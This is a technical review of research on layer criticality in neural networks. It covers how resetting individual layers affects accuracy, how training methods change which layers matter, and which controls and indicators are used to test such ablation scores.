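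This design removes several of the earlier confounds. Every task has two classes and uses the same architecture, and accuracy was high before the weights changed, so poor training can't explain the fragility. The size of the weights doesn't seem to explain it either. The network trained on the easy task was more robust on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, even though its weights varied less than those for the hard task on MNIST and more on Fashion-MNIST.

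However, the experiment doesn't measure layer criticality, because Jankowski and colleagues changed the weights of the whole network at once and never reset layers individually. Their results therefore don't show whether a harder task makes more layers critical or makes the same layers more fragile. They also define a task's complexity by how much accuracy these changes remove. Under that definition, hard tasks produce fragile networks by construction, so only the comparisons that start from image similarity are independent evidence.

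Jankowski and colleagues tested individual layers in DistilBERT, a language model trained to find names in text, but only on that one task. The earliest layers were the least robust to losing the exact size of their weights, while the later ones often worked with only the signs of their weights. This resembles the VGG pattern more than the ResNet one, although DistilBERT has skip connections throughout. They point out that a disturbance near the input passes through every later layer and may grow. If so, an early layer can look critical partly because of its position, regardless of what it has learned.

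## How the training method changes which layers are critical

Two networks with the same layers and the same training images can rely on different layers if they are trained by different methods. Gavrikov and colleagues showed this by scoring the layers of fifty ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Earlier experiments had mostly used simple training procedures, and the researchers wanted to test the ones engineers use in practice.

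The fifty networks came from public collections, so their training methods differ in several ways at once. Standard ImageNet training lasts 90 epochs, for example, but some networks were trained for 180 or 270 epochs and one for 1,000. The training images also vary a little. A few methods add a small number of extra images, and one network was trained only on ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles.

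| Training | Networks | ImageNet accuracy | Main change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (baseline) | 1 | 76.15% | |
| Adversarial | 15 | 54.53–75.81% | Stages 1 and 2 more critical |
| Augmentation | 18 | 60.18–78.09% | A few stage 4 layers more critical |
| Self-supervised | 6 | 68.91–75.31% | Many non-critical layers in stages 2 to 4 |
| Newer recipes | 10 | 77.55–80.34% | First two blocks more critical, later layers less |

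Most training methods are represented by only one network, so it's hard to separate the effect of a method from ordinary variation between training runs. The adversarial group includes a control, a network trained with the same procedure as the others in the group but with an attack strength of zero, so its training images were unaltered.

### Layers that are always critical

The stem, the classifier and the convolution on the skip connection in stage 1 were critical in all fifty networks. Loss of resolution can't explain why that convolution is critical, because it leaves the grid at 56 by 56. The corresponding convolutions in stages 2 to 4 were often critical too, depending on the training method.

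These results support the idea that much of the damage from resetting a whole first block comes from resetting the convolution on the skip connection. But in most networks, the first one-by-one convolution on the main branch of these blocks was also critical, with more exceptions in the deeper stages. Resetting it leaves the skip connection intact, so either the main branch contributes something the network needs, or its random output after the reset is large enough to overwhelm the skip connection's output.

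No layer was non-critical in every network. The three-by-three convolution 3.5 conv2, for example, had an average criticality of 36%, but it scored 95% in a network trained with PixMix, an augmentation method. However, the PixMix networks and one of the self-supervised networks had no non-critical layers at all. Any one of these networks is enough to make the first statement true, even if some layers are non-critical in nearly all the others. A list of layers that can be pruned from one ResNet-50 may therefore be wrong for another.

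One-by-one convolutions tended to be more critical than three-by-three ones, even though they have fewer weights than the three-by-three convolution in the same block.

### Adversarial training

Small changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training makes this harder by training the network on images altered to mislead it. The aim is to find weights *θ* that solve

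$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct category, *δ* the change to the image, *L* the loss and *ε* the attack strength. The inner part looks for the most damaging change of limited size, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Finding the worst change exactly isn't practical. These networks used an approximation with three steps, each of which changes the picture in a direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within the limit. For some networks, the limit applied to the largest change in any single pixel value. For others, it applied to the length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squares.

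Networks trained against stronger attacks have higher average layer criticality, with no clear difference between the two kinds of limit. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that these networks use more of their capacity.

Adversarial training increases criticality mainly in stages 1 and 2. Stage 3 becomes slightly more critical, and stage 4 barely changes or becomes a little less critical than in the baseline. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where Gavrikov and colleagues write that self-supervised training and newer recipes make early layers more important and under-use deeper ones, while adversarial training shows "an opposite trend". The layer-by-layer results are more reliable than the abstract, and they show that adversarial training also makes early layers more critical. Gavrikov and colleagues may have meant that it raises criticality overall, whereas the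 other methods leave more layers non-critical.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also points to the early layers, but uses a different method. It retrained parts of networks adversarially to see which parts had to change. The initial layers were important on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the middle layers mattered too, but leaving the first two groups of layers out of the retraining still made the network much less robust.

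A related score puts the most critical layer near the output. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, looked for the most harmful small change to one layer's weights:

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\le\,0.1\lVert\theta_i\rVert}R(\theta_i+\Delta)-R(\theta_i)$$

Here *R* is the loss on attacked images, and the change Δ can be at most a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.63% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The worst change to one convolution in the last block of stage 4 lowered this accuracy by 53.03 points, to 0.60%, while the worst change to a convolution in stage 2 lowered it by only 2.86 points.

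This doesn't contradict the fifty-network study, which reports how adversarial training changes each layer's score relative to a baseline. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their layer scores with those of an ordinary network, so the stage 4 convolution may be just as critical without adversarial training. A small, carefully chosen change is also a different test from replacing all of a layer's weights with random values.

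Zhu and colleagues then used their score to decide which layer to fine-tune on ordinary images. Fine-tuning the least critical layer raised ordinary accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44% and left accuracy on attacked images at 53.65%. Fine-tuning the most critical layer gave nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on attacked images fell to 52.48%. The least critical layer's advantage of about one point on attacked images disappeared when they fine-tuned the two least critical layers together.

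### Augmentation

Augmentation alters the training pictures, for example by distorting their colours or adding noise, and usually keeps their labels. In the fifty-network study, it affected criticality less than adversarial training did. It tended to raise average criticality, mostly by small amounts, and the affected layers varied with the augmentation method.

The exceptions were four layers in stage 4 (4.0 downsample, 4.1 conv2, 4.2 conv2 and 4.2 conv3), which Gavrikov and colleagues found more critical with every augmentation method. All eighteen networks were compared with the same baseline network, which weakens this evidence. If the baseline's scores for these layers happened to be low, because of its training run or the random weights drawn for the test, every comparison would show an increase. The network trained with zero attack strength could serve as a second baseline.

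PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and similar patterns, had a much larger effect. The two PixMix networks had the highest average criticality of all fifty. One trained for 180 epochs but the other for only 90, so longer training can't be the main reason.

### Self-supervised training and newer recipes

Self-supervised methods train the convolutions without labels, often by rewarding the network for giving similar outputs to differently altered copies of the same picture. Researchers then train the classifier on top with the usual labels. In the networks trained with three such methods (DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV), many layers in stages 2 to 4 were non-critical, and the early layers were slightly more critical than in the baseline. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training produces "shorter decision functions", in which the network relies more on its early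 layers.

The fourth method, SimCLRv2, breaks this pattern. Its network had no non-critical layers, and its scores resembled those of PixMix. Accuracy doesn't explain the exception, since SimCLRv2's 74.90% is close to DINO's 75.28% and SwAV's 75.31%. Because SimCLRv2 also trains without labels, the absence of labels is probably not the cause of the pattern. The cause may be some other feature that DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV share.

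The low scores also apply only to ImageNet classification, but the convolutions originally learned a self-supervised task. A layer that the classifier hardly needs may have been important for that task.

The newer recipes combine many adjustments to ordinary supervised training and often train for more epochs. They made the first two residual blocks more critical and the deeper layers less critical. If these recipes make networks less confident, that could explain part of the decrease, because the score depends on confidence, but it wouldn't readily explain the increase in the first two blocks.

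### Does criticality in deep layers reflect shape?

Gavrikov and colleagues hypothesize that augmentation may make stage 4 more critical because the network relies more on shape. Deeper layers respond to more complex features, which in photographs tend to be shapes, while early layers respond more to texture. Earlier work had found that the augmentations in the study make networks respond more to shape. The newer recipes also seem to fit this hypothesis, since they make early layers more critical and, in the same earlier work, made networks favour texture more.

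The argument depends on how one measures whether a network uses shape. The usual test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. If the network classifies that picture as a boat, it has relied on shape. ImageNet networks mostly relied on texture, which led to the widespread view that they have a texture bias.

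Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the "texture" in these pictures often contains pieces of outlines and covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of the network's original accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape and a three-by-three grid to disrupt mainly the overall shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges.

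| Accuracy kept after disrupting | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, newer recipe | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The standard ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. The newer recipe made it less dependent on both, so its stronger early layers can't simply mean greater dependence on texture. However, shuffling the pieces of an image leaves the texture intact, and a network that keeps 62% of its accuracy after shuffling is evidently good at using what remains. It could therefore perform well without texture but still rely on texture when shape and texture conflict, which would reconcile the two results.

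Burgert and colleagues didn't test individual layers, so they haven't shown that stage 4 has nothing to do with shape. Their method is also flawed, because shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces and some training methods use alterations that resemble the test. But their results undermine the assumption that a network uses either texture or shape, with early layers responsible for texture and deep layers for shape. The outlines of small parts count as shape, and a network might detect them well before stage 4.

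A network can score high on the conflict test and still recognize shapes poorly. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found that networks trained on restyled pictures scored high on shape bias but were poor at detecting abstract shapes embedded in natural scenes. Several of the eighteen augmentation networks were also trained on restyled pictures.

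One network in the augmentation group was trained with augmentation meant to encourage the use of texture. If every augmentation method, including this one, made the same deep layers more critical, shape can't be the common explanation.

A more direct test would be to reset one of the stage 4 layers and compare the damage on smoothed and shuffled pictures. If the layer mainly handles shape, resetting it should do more damage on the smoothed pictures, where the network has to rely on shape.

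### Average layer criticality and accuracy

Gavrikov and colleagues also asked whether a network's average layer criticality correlates with its ImageNet accuracy. Across all fifty networks, the Spearman rank correlation was −0.46, so networks with higher average criticality tended to be less accurate. Among the 35 networks that were not adversarially trained, it was −0.17. If criticality and accuracy were unrelated, a sample of 35 would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a third of the time.

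Most of the original correlation therefore comes from adversarial training, which affects both accuracy and average criticality. As the largest allowed change to a pixel value rises from 0.5 to 8 (out of 255), accuracy falls from 73.74% to 54.53%, while average criticality rises. The correlation doesn't mean that higher criticality makes a network less accurate.

Gavrikov and colleagues say that a causal connection is unlikely. The data don't support one, but they can't rule it out either, because the networks differ in many other ways. The average also doesn't show which layers are critical. A training recipe could raise the scores of early layers and lower those of later ones without changing the average.

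They note, however, that PixMix improves several measures of safety as well as accuracy, and suggest, citing Chatterji and colleagues, that more criticality may go with "better" networks. But Chatterji and colleagues found that *lower* network criticality went with better generalization across architectures, and stated that the overall measure matters, not the number of critical modules. Network criticality is also a different quantity from average layer criticality, so their result can't support a link in either direction between average layer criticality and accuracy.

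The individual networks don't show a simple link between accuracy and the number of critical layers. Every layer was critical in the networks trained with PixMix and SimCLRv2, but the PixMix networks were more accurate than the baseline (77.36% and 78.09%) and the SimCLRv2 network was less accurate (74.90%).

### Corrupted images and other architectures

All the scores in the fifty-network study come from ordinary validation photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues proposed repeating the measurements on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, and on other architectures, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. No published study seems to have done this while also varying the training method, but some related work covers parts of the question.

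Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, trained simple classifiers on the outputs of different layers of ResNet-50s and compared their performance on clean and corrupted images. Two augmentation methods and a newer training recipe narrowed the gap between the two in the deeper layers but hardly changed it in the shallow ones. In the fifty-network study, newer recipes made the early blocks more critical. If that also holds for this recipe, the layers that training makes more critical aren't necessarily the ones it makes more robust.

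Yang and colleagues then froze the shallow layers early in training and kept training the deeper ones. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the shallow layers to earlier weights partway through training, then updating them only slowly, raised it to 43.1%. In a ResNet-18, even freezing the shallow layers at epoch 0, which under their algorithm leaves them at their random starting weights, gave better results on corrupted images than normal training.

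This is compatible with the stem being critical in all fifty ResNet-50s, because the deeper layers in Yang and colleagues' networks could adapt to the random weights during the rest of training.

Mason-Williams and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues had already found critical and non-critical layers in transformers, in vision transformers and in MLP-Mixers, which use fully connected layers in place of convolutions or attention. The contrast between critical and non-critical layers therefore isn't limited to convolutional networks, but that work doesn't show whether the training method changes it in the same way in other architectures.

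*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) comes closest to the proposed follow-ups and includes corrupted images. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one block at a time with its average value, rather than replacing weights. For comparison, they added a disturbance of the same size at the same place, with its channels shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block computed.

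On ordinary ImageNet images, removing a block lowered accuracy by an average of 2.10 points in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, but by 0.34 points in the smallest MambaVision, which combines attention with layers that process the image patches as a sequence. Removing a block from DeiT-Small lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, while in MambaVision the two had almost the same effect.

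Kousar and Zia tested one released network per architecture and size, so they can't separate the effects of architecture and training. Their control would still be useful for the fifty ResNet-50s, because random replacement alone can't distinguish between two reasons adversarial training might make stages 1 and 2 more critical. The network might rely more on what those layers compute, or it might be more sensitive to any disturbance there.

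## What a high or low score says about internal computation

A layer may get a high score because resetting it to random weights removes a computation the network needs, or because later layers can't handle the random signal they then receive. A low score can mean that the network doesn't use the layer, or that another layer does the same job.

### Two blocks, one job

Suppose a small residual network classifies pictures as "cat" or "not cat", and half the pictures show cats. The skip connection carries a running total that starts at zero. Block A adds 1 for a cat and subtracts 1 for anything else, and block B independently does the same. The network outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. A block with random weights adds a number between −0.9 and 0.9 that is unrelated to the picture.

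| Blocks with random weights | Total for a picture of a cat | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| A only | 0.1 to 1.9 | 100% |
| B only | 0.1 to 1.9 | 100% |
| A and B | −1.8 to 1.8 | 50% |

Each block has a criticality of zero when measured by additional mistakes, but the network can only guess when both are removed. Using cosine distance instead hardly helps. If the network turns a total of *t* into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3t})$ for "cat", removing one block lowers *t* from 2 to 1 and the probability from 99.8% to 95.3%. The cosine distance between the two outputs is only about 0.001.

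The problem shows up only when both blocks are random at once. Let $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ be the accuracy lost by replacing A, B and both. The interaction

$$\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B$$

is 50 points here. It would be −50 if the blocks worked in sequence and losing either one reduced the network to guessing, because losing the second would then cost nothing more. Testing every pair of ResNet-50's sixteen residual blocks takes 120 extra measurements, and testing every pair of its 54 layers takes 1,431. Pairs would still miss a job that any one of three blocks can do alone.

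Compensation produces the same scores as duplication. Suppose block B adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 2 for a cat and −2 for anything else, and block A normally gets it there by itself. B then adds nothing in the intact network and takes over only when A fails. Resetting either block alone is harmless, and resetting both destroys the classification, so even joint replacement can't distinguish a permanent duplicate from a backup. Recording B's output before and after resetting A would, because a backup's output changes while a duplicate's stays the same. Zhang and colleagues and Gavrikov and colleagues score only the final output, so their results can't show which one a network has.

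### Resetting non-critical layers together

A network usually fails when layers that are non-critical on their own are reset together. Zhang and colleagues first tested this on a fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers and a classifier. In wide networks of this kind, resetting any single layer above the first to its starting weights does little damage, but resetting all five upper layers at once made the network fail. Resetting two of every three layers did slightly less damage, and resetting every other layer did little, so about half the layers could be reset together.

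In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, resetting every block except the first of each stage left ResNet-18 working fairly well, but it has only four blocks to reset this way, and deeper networks did poorly. ResNet-50 did slightly better when only the blocks in stages 1 and 4 were reset, and better still when every second block was reset. ResNet-152 also did much better when only a chosen half of its layers was reset.

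Small disturbances from many reset layers can add up, so a network's failure when those layers are reset together doesn't prove that they were backups for one another. Suppose a network has fifty residual blocks with uniform random weights, as in the earlier example, and each block adds an output with 1/36 of the mean square of its input. After all fifty, the mean square has grown by a factor of $(1+1/36)^{50}\approx 3.9$, and about three-quarters of it is noise. Resetting every other block may work better because it creates fewer disturbances, or because the trained blocks in between correct some of the error. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen blocks would show whether the alternation matters.

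Finding the best group by trying every one is impractical in a deep network, though Zhang and colleagues note that it is possible in principle. The 12 blocks considered in ResNet-50 allow 4,096 groups, but the 46 in ResNet-152 allow about 70 trillion.

The joint result also limits the claim that a trained network has fewer effective weights than its total count. Zhang and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose that returning a fraction *ρ* of a network's *m* weights to their starting values raises its training error by at most *ε*. Then

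$$\text{test error after the reset}\;\le\;\text{training error before it}+\varepsilon+B\big((1-\rho)m,\,n\big)$$

where *n* is the number of training images and *B* is a penalty that grows with the number of weights. All the weights in *ρ* have to go back at the same time, so adding up layers that are non-critical only singly makes *ρ* too large. The researcher also has to pick the layers before seeing the training data, or pay a further penalty for trying several guesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on counting weights are usually too loose to mean much for networks of this size.

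### Layers that never learned anything

Resetting layers in a trained network doesn't show whether another network could perform well without training those layers, so Zhang and colleagues trained new ResNets in two ways. In some, they froze all but the first block of each stage at their random starting weights and trained the rest of the network. In others, they removed the same blocks before training. The table gives the test errors.

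| Network | CIFAR-10: intact | CIFAR-10: frozen | CIFAR-10: removed | ImageNet: intact | ImageNet: frozen | ImageNet: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 11.74% | 9.23% | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 9.21% | 9.23% | 32.78% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% | 31.74% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

The three networks differ only in how many later blocks each stage has. Removing those blocks reduces all three to the same four-block network, so the error after removal is the same at every depth.

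In ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, resetting one block after training adds only about 0.7 points to the error on average. With 46 of the 50 blocks frozen at random values throughout training, the error is 35.75%, and without them it is 41.50%. The random blocks therefore reduce the error by almost six points, even though they have learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random mixing and the non-linear steps that follow it.

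A block with a re-initialization score near zero can still compute something useful with its starting weights, as the upper layers of a VGG seem to.

ResNet-50 reverses the order, with an ImageNet error of 44.36% when the blocks are frozen and 41.50% when they are missing. It also does worse with frozen blocks on CIFAR-10, where the deeper networks do about equally well either way. It isn't clear why 12 random blocks hurt on ImageNet when 29 help. Zhang and colleagues give no error ranges for these runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the reversal appears on both datasets.

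The frozen networks also perform far better than finished networks in which the same blocks are reset together. The trained layers of a frozen network can adapt to their random neighbours during training, but a finished network gets no further training after the reset. The joint failure therefore reflects how the layers of one finished network depend on each other more than it reflects what the task requires.

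### When the replacement does the damage

In a network without skip connections, a layer can get a high criticality score even if it only copies its input unchanged. Removing the layer would make no difference, but replacing its weights with random ones would scramble its channels and leave the next layer unable to use them.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing part of a network can hurt its performance. Deletion removes information about the current input that later parts need, while spoofing inserts false information. With spoofing, later parts may treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and respond unpredictably.

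To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f_a(x),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the original network's output, $f_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

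Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average value, and 17.7% as much as using its value from another sentence. All four replacements remove the component's information about the current sentence, so for a typical component, at least two-thirds of the damage from the usual methods was due to spoofing.

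The percentages don't carry over to randomizing a convolution's weights, because random weights still pass on some information about the image. Randomizing could therefore even do less damage than replacing the layer's output with the best constant. It can overstate a layer's importance by giving later layers misleading input, or understate it by leaving usable information in place.

Experiments on averaged networks show how much damage a wrong signal size can do in image classifiers. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, matched up the channels of two separately trained networks and averaged their weights. The resulting networks performed badly. Matched channels typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so the average of two such channels has only

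$$0.5+0.5\times 0.4=0.7$$

times the variance of either one. Further losses accumulate in deeper layers. By the last layers of a VGG and a ResNet-50, the variance had fallen more than tenfold, and the networks could hardly tell one image from another.

Jordan and colleagues then rescaled and shifted each channel to restore its mean and standard deviation. For ResNet-50s on ImageNet, this reduced the barrier between the two original networks from 76% to 20%. The correction adds no new learned patterns, so most of the damage must have come from the size of the signals.

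A similar effect could influence path-based module criticality. Halfway along the straight path from the initial to the trained weights, a module's output is the average of its outputs at the two ends. If those outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their average has half that variance. In a ResNet, the block then adds less to the skip connection than later blocks were trained to receive, which may explain some of the rise in error along the path.

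### Weight size and the training recipe

Weight decay and stored batch-normalization statistics could make the damage from random weights differ between training recipes. This is an inference from how the operations work, and no published experiment seems to have tested it for layer criticality.

A layer could look critical in one network and non-critical in another that computes the same function, because batch normalization cancels the scale of the convolution before it. Suppose we halve all the weights of one convolution in a trained network, halve the stored means that follow it and divide the stored variances by four. Ignoring the tiny constant *ε*, the rescaled network gives the same output as the original for every image. If we then put the same random weights into that convolution in both networks, the rescaled network divides the random outputs by a standard deviation half as large,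 so they come out twice as large (apart from a fixed offset). The layer could therefore look critical only in the rescaled network.

Training recipes apply weight decay at different strengths and for different lengths of time, so they may leave layers with weights of different sizes. Gavrikov and colleagues matched the random weights to each recipe's initialization, but not to the size of the trained weights or to the stored variances. If a recipe leaves the weights in stage 4 small, random replacements may produce outputs that are too large and raise the scores. If it leaves them large, the random outputs may be so weak that a block adds almost nothing to what the skip connection carries.

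Scale can't explain the whole phenomenon, since Zhang and colleagues also found a sharp contrast between layers in networks trained without weight decay or batch normalization. But they compared layers within a network. Scale is more likely to distort comparisons between training recipes, because weight decay can change the scale of the same layer from one network to the next. A first check would be to calculate the ratio of random to stored variance for every layer in the fifty ResNet-50s and see whether it predicts the scores.

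Pruning research offers indirect evidence. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) describes a mismatch in the opposite direction, where removing weights reduces a layer's variance but batch normalization still divides by the old, larger value, so the outputs cluster around their mean. *EagleEye* (2020) evaluated pruned versions of MobileNet V1, a small image classifier, on ImageNet. Accuracy measured with recomputed statistics predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than accuracy measured with the old ones. This implies that the outdated statistics affected some networks' accuracy more than others', and they could distort the ranking of layers by criticality in the same way.

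### Controls for the replacement

The cheapest control is to give the random weights *r* the same overall size as the trained weights *θ*:

$$r'=r\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Replacing trained weights with random weights of the same length doesn't guarantee outputs of the same size, because trained weights may favour inputs that vary a lot. For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 9 and 1. If its trained weights are 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, its output has a variance of 9. Random weights of the same length give an average variance of 5.

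A more direct method is to measure the random layer's outputs on some images and correct them to the stored mean and variance. Recomputing the statistics of the batch-normalization layer that immediately follows has the same effect. The correction should be made separately for each channel. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* points out that one factor for a whole layer works only if all its channels are affected about equally, and that a few nearly dead channels can distort it. Its method corrects each channel separately but moves unreliable correction factors back towards 1. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) uses the same repair, which needs a small set of images but no labels or further training.

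If a layer still scores high after this correction, the size of its outputs isn't the reason. But its channels are still scrambled, so the layer that only copies its input would stay critical. Random mixtures of the right size are no more useful to the next layer than ones of the wrong size.

Replacing activations instead of weights avoids the scrambling. In a residual block, a researcher can replace *F*(*x*) with its average over many images, as Kousar and Zia did for whole blocks. A block in stage 3 of ResNet-50 needs 1,024 averages, one per channel, or 200,704 if every position has its own. The average can still be a value that later layers never receive in normal use. For example, if a channel is 0 for half the images and 10 for the other half, its average is 5.

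Resampling replaces *F*(*x*) with *F*(*x*′), computed from another image *x*′. The block really produces these values, but they may conflict with the intact copy of *x* on the skip connection. For example, the next block might receive features of a goldfish from one source and features of a fire engine from the other. Li and Janson's best constant avoids much of this conflict, but it requires a separate optimization for each component, which starts from the average and improves it by gradient descent.

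None of the three controls works for a whole layer in a plain network because, as with zeroing, no information about the image gets past the layer. They are therefore useful mainly for residual blocks and individual channels.

Joint replacement also needs a control for the number of layers replaced. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all six full-attention layers from a small 24-layer language model and compared the result with removing six layers at random. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from about 48% to 21% in both cases, so by this measure it didn't matter which layers they removed.

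Borobia and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to real text. Perplexity was 625 without the attention layers and averaged 41,154 over five random removals, but that average is so high because one random set included the model's first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, better than the targeted removal, so the overall average is weak evidence that the attention layers are relatively safe to remove. The researchers rightly urge caution about the comparison. Random groups of ResNet layers could give equally uneven results if some include the stem, so the control should draw only from layers that are non-critical when tested individually, and a report should list each group's result.

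### What the layer does, for which images and through which channels

Even if these controls rule out damage from the replacement, the score is still only one number per layer. A layer that detects circles can have the same score as one that detects stripes, so finding out which patterns a layer responds to takes a different kind of experiment.

The average also doesn't show which images the network misclassifies after a reset. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. If a classifier starts with perfect accuracy, resetting one layer could make it misclassify every ship and nothing else, while resetting another could make it misclassify a tenth of the images in each class. Both resets would lower accuracy by ten percentage points. Reporting accuracy by class would show the difference and requires no additional forward passes.

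Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, investigated where networks store exceptions. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label, which a network can learn only by memorizing the image. They then rewound one layer or group of layers at a time to earlier checkpoints and measured accuracy separately on the correctly and wrongly labelled images.

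Rewinding the last few layers had little effect on the memorized images, although earlier research had suggested that those layers do the memorizing. The networks learned few of the wrong labels before epoch 30, yet rewinding most individual layers to weights from before that point didn't make the network forget those labels. The layers that mattered for the wrong labels were similar to those that mattered for the correct ones, and their depth differed between a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Even a separate score for memorized images therefore didn't identify a layer devoted to memorization.

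A layer can be necessary for producing an answer without being the only place that stores the information needed for it. Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the repaired network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those images. The other layers must have kept enough information to recover those labels.

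Brief retraining on unrelated images is also a useful test for a layer with a high criticality score. If it restores the layer's function, the network probably depended more on a compatible connection at that point than on anything specific the layer had learned. The test doesn't strictly measure layer criticality, because it allows retraining and the batch-normalization statistics changed along with the weights.

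Maini and colleagues found a clearer pattern at the level of channels. They searched for the smallest set of channels or single units whose removal changes the network's prediction for a given image. For memorized images, removing about five was often enough, far fewer than for ordinary images. These channels were scattered over several layers. A layer score can't reveal such a set, because resetting a layer replaces all its channels at once and leaves the set's members in other layers unchanged.

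They could also choose in advance where memorization would happen. During training, they kept some units active for every image and assigned each image a few others that were active only when that image came up. Switching off the image-specific units afterwards reduced accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, but only slightly reduced accuracy on correctly labelled training images. The correctly labelled images that the network then misclassified tended to be atypical or ambiguous, so the image-specific units did more than store wrong labels.

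## Testing criticality against other evidence about layers

Measuring the criticality of every layer in one ResNet-50 takes about 1.6 million forward passes. If researchers could tell from the weights alone which layers are critical, they could skip these passes. An unrelated measurement that identified the same layers would also suggest that criticality reflects something about the layers themselves and not only the choice of replacement.

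### Indicators read from the weights

Zhang and colleagues found no clear link in their MNIST network between a layer's criticality and the distance that training moved its weights from their starting values. Chatterji and colleagues tried another measure of distance in a ResNet-18, the operator norm of the change, which is the most the change can stretch any input. Critical and non-critical modules didn't differ on that measure either.

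Distance is a poor guide because the effect of a change depends on its direction. Each output number of ResNet-50's layer 3.5 conv2 is a weighted sum of 2,304 inputs. Suppose each input is 1 or −1, and training shifts every weight by 0.001. If the shifts go up or down at random, the output typically changes by 0.001 × √2304, or about 0.05. If they all match the signs of the inputs, it changes by 0.001 × 2304, or 2.3. The weights move equally far in both cases, but the second change is 48 times larger and exceeds the layer's typical output at its starting weights, which is about 1.4. The operator norm accounts for direction, but only for the worst case, and real images may rarely produce inputs in that direction.

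Chatterji and colleagues also compared the spectra of a critical and a non-critical module during training. The spectrum is the set of singular values of the weight matrix, which describe how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. The two spectra looked similar. Two modules are weak evidence, but there is reason to expect the same result in other modules, because shuffling a layer's output channels changes none of its singular values but makes the next layer apply its weights to the wrong channels.

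Some researchers nevertheless use the spectrum to grade layers without any data. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney fit a power law to the eigenvalues *λ* of $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the singular values of the weight matrix *W*:

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

where *ρ* is the density of eigenvalues. In their theory, an *α* between 2 and 6 indicates a well-trained layer, a higher value an underfitted one and a lower value an overfitted one. At a workshop of the ICML conference, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025), in *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, tested *α* and several related metrics on critical and non-critical layers.

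Mason-Williams and colleagues used the 100 six-layer digit classifiers in which only resetting the first layer to its starting weights did serious damage. The average *α* of the trained layers ranged from 3.8 to 4.8, so by this metric, all six were well trained. They then compared the network's accuracy with the *α* of the replacement weights, which were either starting weights or new random ones. They expected a strong negative correlation if *α* had predictive power. Averaged over layers, the Spearman correlation was −0.053 and Kendall's *τ* was −0.035.

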